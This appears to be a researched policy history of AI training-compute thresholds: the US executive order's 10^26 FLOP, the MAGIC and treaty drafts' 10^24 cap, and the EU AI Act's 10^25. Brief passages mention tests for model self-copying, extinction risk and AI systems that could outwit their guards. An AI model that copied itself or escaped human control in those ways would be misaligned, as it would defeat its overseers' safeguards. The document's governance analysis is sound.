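On the central estimate, 10^26 FLOP is about five times GPT-4's training compute, 10^25 is about half of it, and 10^24 is about a twentieth. At any value in the interval, GPT-4 would have fallen below a 10^26 threshold and well above a 10^24 one, but it would have exceeded 10^25 only in part of the interval.

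It is less certain that GPT-4 exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If the true figure was near the bottom of the interval, GPT-4 fell just short, and a rule at that level would not have covered the best-known model of 2023. This is unlikely because most of the interval is above 10^25, but a regulator who wanted to be certain of covering GPT-4 would have had to ask OpenAI for the number.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3 and an eighth as much as GPT-4. That is above a threshold of 10^24 and about a quarter of one at 10^25. If the estimate is right, a 10^24 cap in force at the time would have prevented OpenAI from training the model that made chatbots popular.

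This estimate is weaker than the one for GPT-4. Epoch AI marks it "Speculative" and isn't sure of the parameter count. The count may be 175 billion, the same as GPT-3's, since OpenAI placed a model from the GPT-3 family in the GPT-3.5 series. Microsoft researchers gave the same number in a paper but reportedly withdrew it because they did not know the count. If 175 billion is correct, the compute estimate implies about 2.5 trillion training tokens, eight times as many as for GPT-3.

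Google's PaLM, which took almost the same amount of compute, is a more certain example of a model above 10^24 FLOP, because Google published how many chips it used and for how long. Developers had therefore passed 10^24 FLOP by April 2022, even if the estimates for OpenAI's models are wrong.

### What the dates allow

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute were public before governments and treaty drafters chose their thresholds. Cottier's appeared in April 2023, the SemiAnalysis details in July, and Hotz's higher figure in August. The US executive order followed at the end of October, and EU negotiators reached their agreement in December. Anyone drafting a threshold that autumn could have looked up GPT-4's approximate compute and set a limit above or below it.

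The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example four days before the SemiAnalysis article appeared, so it could not have relied on that article. Anderljung and colleagues could have known the April estimate, and those who worked at OpenAI may have known the real number. Government officials may also have had it from OpenAI, which had said it would share details privately. Anyone who had the real number would not have needed the public estimates.

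The dates show only that drafters could have set the autumn thresholds by reference to GPT-4. The claim that they did so is an inference unless they gave that reason themselves.

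## October 2023: the United States chooses 10^26

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) made 10^26 the first compute threshold that any government put into force. The figure had previously appeared as an example in a white paper's appendix.

The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. A company had to describe any current or planned training, state who held the finished model's parameters, and explain how it protected both from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report the results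 of any tests they had run on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, find flaws in software, influence real events or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The order did not forbid anyone to train a model. A developer could use 10^27 operations or more if it filed its reports, and section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a run whose test results looked bad. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz complained in 2024 about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", as KSL reported, but the order did not cap compute.

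The order came closest to a prohibition in a separate part about cloud companies. It called for regulations requiring American providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on rented chips, and to bar foreign resellers from selling the providers' services unless the resellers reported such customers too. Even under these rules, a foreign customer could train a large model as long as the provider or reseller reported it to the government.

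### The three numbers

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters the reporting rules would cover, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these figures applied:

- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins
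- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster

The words "integer or floating-point" closed a possible loophole. Some chips can do part of the training in integer arithmetic, and a rule that counted only floating-point operations would have missed that part.

The cluster figure is a theoretical peak speed. To count as one cluster, the machines had to be in a single data centre and be linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would reach the general model threshold in:

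10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At 50 percent utilisation the same run takes about 23 days, and over the usual range of 20 to 60 percent it takes between 19 and 58 days. The cluster rule therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in a few weeks to two months. The order doesn't say whether its drafters chose the two thresholds together, and both are powers of ten, so the fit between them may be a coincidence.

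In the common 16-bit format, 10^20 operations per second is the peak of roughly 100,000 H100s. But the order didn't specify a number format, and at the 8-bit speed that Clark assumed, about 50,000 would be enough. Either way, the cluster threshold was far above the capacity of the 25,000 A100s on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Their combined 16-bit peak was 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thirteenth of the threshold.

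A developer could also exceed the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster. About 26,000 H100s running at half their 16-bit peak reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, and their combined peak is below 10^20 operations per second in either format. An American company doing this would still have had to report the model. The interim rule for foreign cloud customers was looser, because it applied only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 per second. It would not have applied to a foreign company that rented the 26,000 chips for three months.

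### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the scaling laws published around 2020 had convinced him that compute was central to AI's importance in international affairs. He and a few colleagues brought that view into government in 2021 and began with export controls on chips. This explains why the rule counts operations, but not why the threshold is 10^26 rather than 10^25 or 10^27.

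The closest thing to a documented reason for 10^26 comes from outside the government. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he recommended security rules for developers of powerful AI. He suggested that the rules could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". At the hearing, he left out the number but kept the comparison, according to the U.S. Senate's transcript.

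Alstott had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House, and RAND helped with the order. Some of the evidence for RAND's role comes from an opponent, Senator Ted Cruz, who demanded details from RAND in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. According to the report, these staff included a senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title. The letter also includes RAND's more modest account, that it provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

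The order did not fully adopt Alstott's six recommendations, although Cruz wrote that it captured all of them. Alstott wanted to require developers to maintain good security, but section 4.2 required them to report whatever security they had. He also wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models before, during and after training, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones, but the order had developers report their own test results.

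The cluster numbers also differ. Alstott's example of a cluster worth reporting had more than 10,000 advanced chips. If those are H100s, their 16-bit peak is 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of the order's figure. At half that rate, they would need almost eight months to perform 10^26 operations. So if the drafters started from Alstott's proposals, they kept his number for models and raised his number for clusters about tenfold.

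The other main piece of evidence is a 2024 Associated Press story carried by KSL. It reported that the people who wrote the American and Californian rules saw them as an imperfect starting point for separating the best existing systems from a more powerful next generation. This matches Alstott's reason, but the story paraphrases the view without attributing it to anyone by name.

In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Where the commitments referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any model then released, including GPT-4. The White House was thus already using existing models as its reference point three months before it adopted a FLOP threshold.

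### Whether the number was meant to exceed every existing model

Many later writers assume that the government set its threshold above the largest model of the day. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, places a threshold of 10^26 above the frontier, 10^25 at the frontier and 10^24 below it.

Alstott's "several times larger" is well supported as a description of where the number fell. By Epoch AI's central estimate, 10^26 is about five times GPT-4's training compute. More than a year later, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model that had crossed the threshold.

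This reason is documented for Alstott's testimony and for the unnamed people the Associated Press described. The order's drafters probably chose 10^26 for the same reason, given the dates and RAND's part in the drafting, but that is an inference.

Cost may also explain the choice of 10^26. Clark estimated that a run of that size would cost up to $104 million, and thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run. If the administration wanted to deal with only a handful of rich companies, it could have arrived at 10^26 without looking at GPT-4. The drafters may also have borrowed the figure from the July white paper.

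The number alone can't show which of these explanations is correct, because they all lead to the same power of ten. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered GPT-4, while a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost a developer around $1 billion. Anyone who wanted a round number above the compute used for existing models, within reach of their successors and out of reach for small firms would have chosen 10^26.

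According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used for the largest models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a model with five times GPT-4's compute was about one year's growth beyond GPT-4. The government could reasonably expect its first reports on such models soon, and since companies had to report planned training, some could arrive before any model had crossed the threshold.

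### The biological figure

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, about a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs around $110,000. A well-funded university laboratory could afford that, so the usual argument that compute thresholds don't affect academics does not apply here.

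The special rule for biology reflected a worry that AI could help terrorists carry out biological attacks. Alstott told the senators that existing AI could already do so, and that missing information had been the last barrier to such attacks, since making a pathogen requires nothing as hard to obtain as the material for a nuclear bomb. But another witness, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the information barrier was already extremely low and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably mattered more.

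Neither of them proposed a compute threshold for biological models, and the order doesn't explain why it chose 10^23. One plausible reason for the lower number is that such models are smaller. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Heim and Leonie Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Dividing 10^26 by 100 gives 10^24. We can only guess why the drafters went ten times lower. They may have considered biological models more dangerous for their size, or they may have wanted a margin.

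The claim that the government set its thresholds above every existing model is weaker for biology, because Heim and Koessler mention an estimate that already put one model above 10^23. The drafters may have meant to include that model, or they may not have known how much compute it took.

It isn't clear that any compute threshold would work well for biological models. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have published little on how the abilities of these models grow with compute. A low threshold also brings in many more developers. Yet AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a large language model. The drug-discovery program that researchers used to search for poisons designs chemical molecules, and the order set no lower threshold for chemistry, so a program of that kind would have had to reach 10^26 operations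 to be covered.

In the same order that set the 10^23 threshold, Biden commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how generative models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks. The threshold applied before that study had begun, which suggests that the drafters meant it as a placeholder.

### The objection, and the defence that the number was provisional

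Critics of the order objected that training compute is a weak indicator of how dangerous a particular model is. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours governing AI through compute, calls training compute only a high-level proxy. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 threshold "arbitrary". It argues that some of the largest models of 2024 were already capable enough to be used for harm, yet all of them fell below the American threshold.

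Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that people had proposed the metric in good faith but that it was starting to become obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. He also thought a widely used product deserved stricter standards than an exploratory model, a difference that compute does not measure.

The defence of the threshold is that nobody intended it to measure risk precisely. The order's wording supports this, since the figures applied only "until such technical conditions are defined" and the Secretary of Commerce had to keep the eventual definition up to date. Heim and Koessler add that regulators impose duties on large models because the models might be dangerous. Such a precautionary threshold can rise as regulators learn which models are harmless.

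This is a good answer to the objection that the threshold catches harmless models, but a poorer one to the objection in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that it misses dangerous ones. The rule did not trigger closer examination of any model below 10^26. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bill, replied that developers had already tested the existing models for highly hazardous capabilities. That may have been true of the models of 2024, but those tests could not show whether a later model that achieved more with the same compute would have such capabilities.

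Somebody has to revise a provisional number. Heim and Koessler recommended reviewing it at least every couple of months. The Commerce Department published a proposed rule on developers' reports in September 2024, almost a year after the order, and had not finalized it when the order ended four months later.

### After the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In a second order, he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The 10^26 threshold had been in force for almost 15 months, and apparently no released model had exceeded it. By April, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), estimates put two public models above it.

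In its final days, the Biden administration had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls meant to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. The framework again used the 10^26 threshold, placing requirements on "controlled models" trained with more operations than that. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

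By then the threshold had also appeared in state legislation. In February 2024, Wiener had introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer who used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it. Fine-tuning with fewer operations would have produced only a derivative of the original model.

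The reason for choosing 10^26 has to be inferred for the federal order, but it is on record for this bill. Wiener defended the number as a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, and he said that the bill would not cover existing public models. He also treated the number as adjustable, as it was under the order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, citing a version of the critics' objection. He said that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and that a law aimed only at large models could give the public a false sense of security.

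Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models. In comments on the group's draft report, LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" but advised combining them with exemptions, tiered duties and, above all, capability tests. In September 2025 the governor signed a narrower bill by Wiener, Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The law's heaviest duties depend on the size of the company rather than the cost of the training run, and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but no developer needs permission to train.

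New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same thresholds as California's vetoed bill, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to Senate Bill 53. The June version barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not cap training.

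Federal policy has since moved towards capability thresholds. In early June 2026, N2K CyberWire's *Changes to US AI policy landscape* (2026) discussed an executive order on AI that Trump had recently signed. According to an opinion article in The Blaze, the order sets up classified tests, run by the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency, to decide when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to submit the model to the government, which has 30 days to examine it before the developers share it with anyone else. Unlike Biden's reporting rule, such tests can't alert the government to planned training runs.

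## October and November 2023: the first treaty drafts choose 10^24

While the US government was settling on 10^26 FLOP as a reporting threshold, a few campaigners proposed banning almost everyone from training models above 10^24. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the London AI safety research company Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, was an author of all their proposals. The number first appeared in a footnote to a paper he co-wrote, and within three weeks it was the central provision of a draft treaty.

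### A ban with no number

Conjecture proposed banning the largest training runs before the treaty drafts chose a number for the threshold. In July 2023, its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* advised the British government's new AI safety taskforce to adopt two thresholds in FLOP, but gave no figure for either. Training runs at or above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would be closely monitored and regularly audited, and runs at or above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. Conjecture wanted the Taskforce to have the power to halt training runs, because a developer whose finished model fails a safety test still has the model, and may use it internally or have it stolen.

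David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, described the same two thresholds in more detail, again without figures. He wanted to count every computation since September 2021 that had contributed to a model, including the training of an older model that the developer fine-tunes or of a model that wrote some of the training data. He also proposed a unit, the "standard FLOP", that weights each operation by its precision. An 8-bit multiplication would count as 1, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and a 32-bit one as 1.3, so developers would gain little by switching formats.

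Dalrymple's thresholds would rise slightly every day on a fixed schedule, so that capabilities didn't jump when a pause ended. An international board of experts could vote to lower them when researchers found a more efficient way to train. A developer could exceed the Horizon Threshold only if a supermajority of the board found its safety case convincing and every participating country agreed.

### A number in a footnote

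By 13 October 2023, the scheme had a numerical threshold. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, highly secure international laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to train AI above a certain amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis describe this as practical because these companies already track the size of their customers' runs.

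Hausenloy and colleagues refer only to "a set amount of computing power" in the main text. In a footnote, they suggest 10^24 FLOP as appropriate "given current levels of compute usage in frontier models", citing a chart of training compute that they had consulted on the statistics website Our World in Data on 21 September. Another footnote repeats Conjecture's two thresholds and cites Dalrymple on how to define and calculate them.

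That phrase is the only reason the paper gives for the number. It shows that Hausenloy and colleagues looked at existing models, but not whether they wanted the limit above or below them. A limit of 10^24 FLOP was well below the frontier. Google's PaLM had passed it in 2022, and GPT-4 had probably used about twenty times that limit.

The plans for the laboratory suggest that the threshold was meant to be low. MAGIC would start by experimenting with the largest current models, "for example, GPT-4 level", and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe before building anything stronger. If nobody else may work at that level, the limit has to be below GPT-4's training compute. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP meets that condition, but so does 10^25, about half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

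Hausenloy and colleagues also saw that better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. Their answer was to lower the threshold over time.

### "Around the size of ChatGPT"

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) turned the figure from a footnote into a main recommendation, addressed to the governments about to attend Britain's AI Safety Summit. The version online on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, already contains the figure and the argument for it, so neither was added in the September 2025 revision. Miotti and Akash Wasil both worked at Control AI.

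Miotti and Wasil argued that the danger of human extinction comes mainly from scaling, the practice of building ever larger and more autonomous systems. AI companies had begun to publish policies under which they would keep scaling until tests showed that a model was dangerous. Miotti and Wasil thought this reversed the burden of proof in other hazardous industries, where a company must show that a project is safe before starting it.

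They renamed Conjecture's two thresholds the Moratorium Threshold and the Danger Threshold. Only MAGIC could develop AI above the Moratorium Threshold. Between the two, a company would need to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. MAGIC would not regulate AI below the Danger Threshold. They recommended setting the Moratorium Threshold at 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT", and gave no figure for the Danger Threshold.

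The comparison with ChatGPT is roughly right for the service's first version. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-3.5 is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would have been about two fifths of that. But by October 2023, ChatGPT also gave paying customers access to GPT-4, which was far above the cap. The comparison gives a sense of scale but no reason for setting the cap at 10^24 FLOP.

### The reasons for a low cap

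Miotti and Wasil first argued from hardware. They cited a 1998 essay in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated when computers would match the human brain's processing power, and took it to imply AGI sometime in the 2020s. They concluded that AI systems already used "human-level amounts of computing power".

Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 100 million million (10^14) instructions per second, which a single H100 exceeds. The cap limits total operations, so comparing the two requires choosing a length of time. Thirty years at 10^14 operations per second is roughly 10^23 operations, within a factor of ten of the proposed cap of 10^24. But Miotti and Wasil did not make this calculation, and it relies on the doubtful assumption that a machine needs as many operations to learn as a brain performs while growing up.

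They next pointed to GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI had reported that the model scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and the 88th on the law school admission test. These scores show what developers could achieve with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who finds them alarming has a reason to want a limit below that amount, but the scores don't establish how far below it should be.

Miotti and Wasil wrote that frontier systems, which then included GPT-4, were "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks". Their cap was still about twenty times lower than the compute used to train GPT-4, so they needed an argument for the margin.

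Heim's later estimate of what post-training can add would give a reason for the 10^24 FLOP threshold. If improvements after training can be worth up to 20 times the original compute, a developer who starts with 10^24 FLOP might end up with a model like GPT-4. A government that wanted GPT-4 to remain the upper limit could then reasonably choose 10^24. But Heim published this estimate in 2024, after the drafts, so it supports the threshold but doesn't explain how Miotti and Wasil arrived at it.

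Their third reason was that experts expected AGI soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought human-level intelligence could emerge within two to three years. These forecasts can support a FLOP threshold only if the years are converted into compute. The compute used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4, two to three more years of that growth would lead to between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If Amodei had been right and growth had continued, the first human-level model would have used hundreds or thousands of times more compute than the cap allowed.

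This crude calculation suggests that the forecasts are compatible with a cap of 10^25, and perhaps even 10^26. They still support leaving a large margin, because a treaty takes time to negotiate and, as Miotti and Wasil pointed out, new algorithms were making models more powerful at any given level of compute.

Finally, they wrote that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. This was true of most projects in 2023, since a run of that size cost over a million dollars in chip rental. The claim helps answer the worry that a low cap would do too much damage, but it gives no reason to prefer 10^24 to 10^25, because even more development would fit under the higher cap.

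The claim is also based on the number of projects. Counting users would give a different picture, because the few models above 10^24 FLOP included the ones that had made chatbots popular. The claim also becomes less accurate over time. Epoch AI finds that the number of notable models above any given threshold grows faster and faster, and its projections probably undercount models that are no longer near the frontier. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, would be illegal to train under the original cap.

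The best argument for a low cap is that setting it too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low. If the cap is too high, somebody may build AGI before anyone can control it, which Miotti and Wasil think could end in extinction. A cap that is too low would delay some AI that would have been safe. Anyone who accepts these stakes should choose a number that is probably too low.

But Miotti and Wasil stated this argument with the terms reversed. They wrote that if the threshold is "too low", AGI could be developed outside MAGIC, and that if it is "too high", some safe AI development would be delayed. Training above the threshold would be illegal, so a lower threshold would forbid more. They made the same mistake in the next paragraph, shortly before repeating their recommendation of 10^24. They may have been describing the strictness of the rule as too low or too high. Read literally,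 the passage would support a higher cap, but the rest of the paper makes clear that they wanted a strict one.

Even with the terms corrected, the argument that too strict is better than too loose would always favour a lower cap, so 10^23 would be better than 10^24. The claim about ordinary AI development limits how low the cap can go, because a cap of 10^22 would start to affect work that nobody considers dangerous. Together, the two considerations favour a cap below the compute used for GPT-4 and above that used for most academic work, and 10^24 is one of the round numbers in that range. Miotti and Wasil called it an appropriate starting point and left later adjustments to MAGIC. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later chose the same cap for its own draft agreement and explained why in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

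### A letter that named no number

Other campaigners were calling for a treaty at the same time. Miotti and Wasil mention a related proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, cites it alongside theirs.

An open letter on aitreaty.org called for a treaty with "global compute thresholds" on the training of any AI model and a procedure to lower them as algorithms improved. It also proposed a joint safety laboratory, shared access to models within safe limits and a commission to monitor compliance. *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, a Content Engine press release from the run-up to the summit, lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, among the signatories.

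The letter gives no figure for the thresholds and doesn't explicitly call them caps. When a reader on a forum asked whether "threshold" meant a maximum, the reply was only "That is my interpretation, yes." The letter demands that the thresholds fall over time, so they are probably caps, but a government could have agreed to the wording and then only required developers to report training runs above the thresholds.

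### How the draft treaty works

Miotti and Wasil's draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, followed on 1 November. Its Moratorium Threshold starts at 10^24 FLOP and its Danger Threshold at 10^21. The version Wasil posted on a forum around the same time has the same figures.

Countries that joined would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above the Moratorium Threshold, whether civilian or military. This goes further than a compute cap because it also covers finished models. The draft makes no exception for models that already existed, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 and Google could not have kept PaLM.

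Between the thresholds, developers and users would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards. The draft's examples include information security, outside audits, forecasts of dangerous capabilities and numerical estimates of risk.

The draft doesn't explain why this range starts at 10^21, a thousandth of the cap. A run of that size takes one H100 about 23 days and costs around $1,100, so the rules would apply to students and hobbyists. That fits poorly with the promise in *Taking control* that most AI development could go on as before. The lower threshold also determines which hardware countries must report, because the draft defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold. The definition sets no time limit, so it covers a chip a tenth as fast as an H100, which would need less than eight months.

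How hard it would be to train a model in this range depends on what regulators require. *Taking control* would require affirmative evidence of safety, but Miotti and Wasil acknowledged there that AI experts do not know how to provide it. A strict regulator could therefore refuse every application, which would in effect lower the threshold for the ban by a factor of a thousand. The treaty's wording is milder and only requires developers to follow the rules their government considers appropriate.

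A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of how much compute it uses, as a backstop in case someone builds a dangerous system below the cap. But the draft defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and Miotti and Wasil had just used exam results to argue that current systems matched people on some difficult tasks. Countries might well have disagreed about which models the clause already covered.

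The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. The members would meet in Geneva one year later, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The draft calls both thresholds "imperfect proxies" and says the reviews are needed because dangerous systems will require less compute over time, thanks to better algorithms and other improvements, such as new ways of prompting a finished model. Members would also negotiate to create an international agency that could adjust the thresholds, and could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

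Unlike Dalrymple's plan, the draft has no formula for lowering the cap and no voting rule. If one member wanted to lower it to 10^23 and another disagreed, the cap would presumably stay at 10^24 while algorithms improved. A member could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Which operations count

The draft defines a FLOP as a "single-precision (32-bit)" operation. Developers train large models mostly in 16-bit formats, and increasingly in 8-bit ones. If only 32-bit operations count, a developer could train a model the size of GPT-4 in 16 bits and report almost none of the computation.

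A lawyer might argue for a less drastic reading that counts only the additions, because Nvidia's chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. That would halve the total, raising the effective limit for everyone to 2 × 10^24. GPT-4 would still be about ten times over it.

Miotti and Wasil probably did not intend either result. *Taking control* uses the same number without mentioning precision and compares it with ChatGPT, which makes sense only if 16-bit operations count. They may have wanted a standard unit into which inspectors would convert other formats, but the draft contains no conversion rates. With Dalrymple's weights, 10^24 operations in 32 bits would correspond to about 1.1 × 10^24 in 16 bits or 1.3 × 10^24 in 8 bits, so the choice of format would hardly matter. Biden's order had avoided the problem by counting all integer and floating-point operations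 alike.

### Whether a government's number came first

Biden signed that order on 30 October, one day before the date of *Taking control* and two days before the date of the treaty. The 10^24 that Miotti and Wasil used did not originate in the American threshold of 10^26, which is a hundred times higher, because the MAGIC paper had suggested 10^24 more than two weeks before the order. *Taking control* also treats government action as still to come. Its timeline starts with a hypothetical order in which the American or British government bans training above a certain number of FLOP. The European Union did not agree on its threshold until December.

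Hausenloy and colleagues could still have been reacting to the idea of a 10^26 threshold. Their description of the moratorium cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July white paper that used 10^26 as an example, so they had probably seen that figure and chose one a hundred times smaller. The difference in purpose is a reasonable explanation. The white paper was meant to have regulators examine the next generation of models, so a threshold above GPT-4's training compute was enough, whereas MAGIC was supposed to take over work at GPT-4's level from the companies. This explanation is an inference, because the MAGIC paper doesn't compare the two numbers.

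### An exemption for one laboratory

When Wasil posted the treaty online, one commenter pointed out that it would require countries to declare "large concentrations" of advanced hardware but contains no definition of "large". The commenter objected mainly to exempting MAGIC from the cap, a plan that appears in *Taking control* but not in the treaty.

The commenter argued that the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI or the US military. If the threshold were low enough that crossing it was certainly safe, countries would want to cross it for their own important projects. If it were high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. The commenter also thought people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that reserves a dangerous technology for a supposedly more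 responsible group.

Supporters of MAGIC can reply that the danger depends partly on how people do the work. A laboratory without competitors could go slowly, keep its systems off the internet and stop when it could not show that the next step was safe, all of which are hard for companies in a race. This reply is fairly convincing for models slightly above the cap, but much weaker for systems that might outwit the people guarding them, which were the ones the commenter had in mind.

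A cap of 10^24 makes the first half of the objection especially hard to answer, because developers had already trained several models above it, and Miotti and Wasil themselves believed that those models posed no risk of extinction. A government asked to give up such models could point out that they had done no such harm, and would have to be persuaded that the safety margin was worth losing them. The treaty gives the future agency the task of researching highly powerful AI, but does not say whether the agency is exempt from the threshold before the moratorium is lifted.

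## November and December 2023: the European Union moves from 10^26 to 10^25

While campaigners were drafting treaties to cap training at 10^24 FLOP, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, a general law on AI that the Commission had proposed in 2021. On 28 November 2023, the draft singled out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order a month earlier. Eight days later, the threshold had dropped to 10^25 FLOP, which became law. Like the American threshold, it triggers duties but does not prohibit training.

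### How a law about products came to need a FLOP number

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, had built the Act around what AI is used for. A tool for screening job applicants would face strict rules because of its purpose, whichever model it used. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that this approach suited general-purpose models badly. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that only supplied a model had to do little more than cooperate with the firms that built products on it.

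The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its version on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That version put some duties on general-purpose systems, but only for high-risk uses, so a developer could avoid them by ruling out such uses in its terms. The European Parliament had time to react to ChatGPT, and in June 2023 it voted for duties on all foundation models.

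The negotiators could combine the two versions by using tiers. Light duties would apply to every general-purpose model, and heavy ones only to the most capable. They then needed a test for which models belonged in the upper tier.

### What companies and governments wanted

Google rejected a compute threshold in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a lobbying paper from October 2023. It accepted that larger models had so far tended to be more capable when the design, training method and data stayed the same, but said that developers keep changing all three. It pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and to models that learn from the answers of larger ones. It also argued that a compute threshold would treat two models trained with the same number of FLOP alike, even if one had carefully checked data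 and continuous safety testing and the other had neither.

Google thought counting users was no better. A developer learns the number only after release, and a model with a few users in critical sectors may do more damage than one that millions of people use for trivial tasks.

Instead, Google wanted regulators to test finished models, much as they crash-test cars. But it admitted that such tests were "still very nascent", and it wanted voluntary codes to settle the details. If the negotiators had followed this advice, nobody could have said in 2023 which models were in the upper tier. The two-model example is also a better argument against using compute to measure risk than against using it to choose which models to examine. Both models would enter the upper tier, where the careful developer would have less work to do.

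Governments disagreed about whether to have binding rules at all. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models summarised the positions on 1 December. The Parliament insisted on requirements for foundation models. The Commission and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, wanted two tiers. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The French developer Mistral complained about the cost of compliance, and DigitalEurope, an industry association, opposed the tiers. An alliance of smaller European technology companies asked for rules on foundation models, arguing that the burden would otherwise fall on the firms that build products with them.

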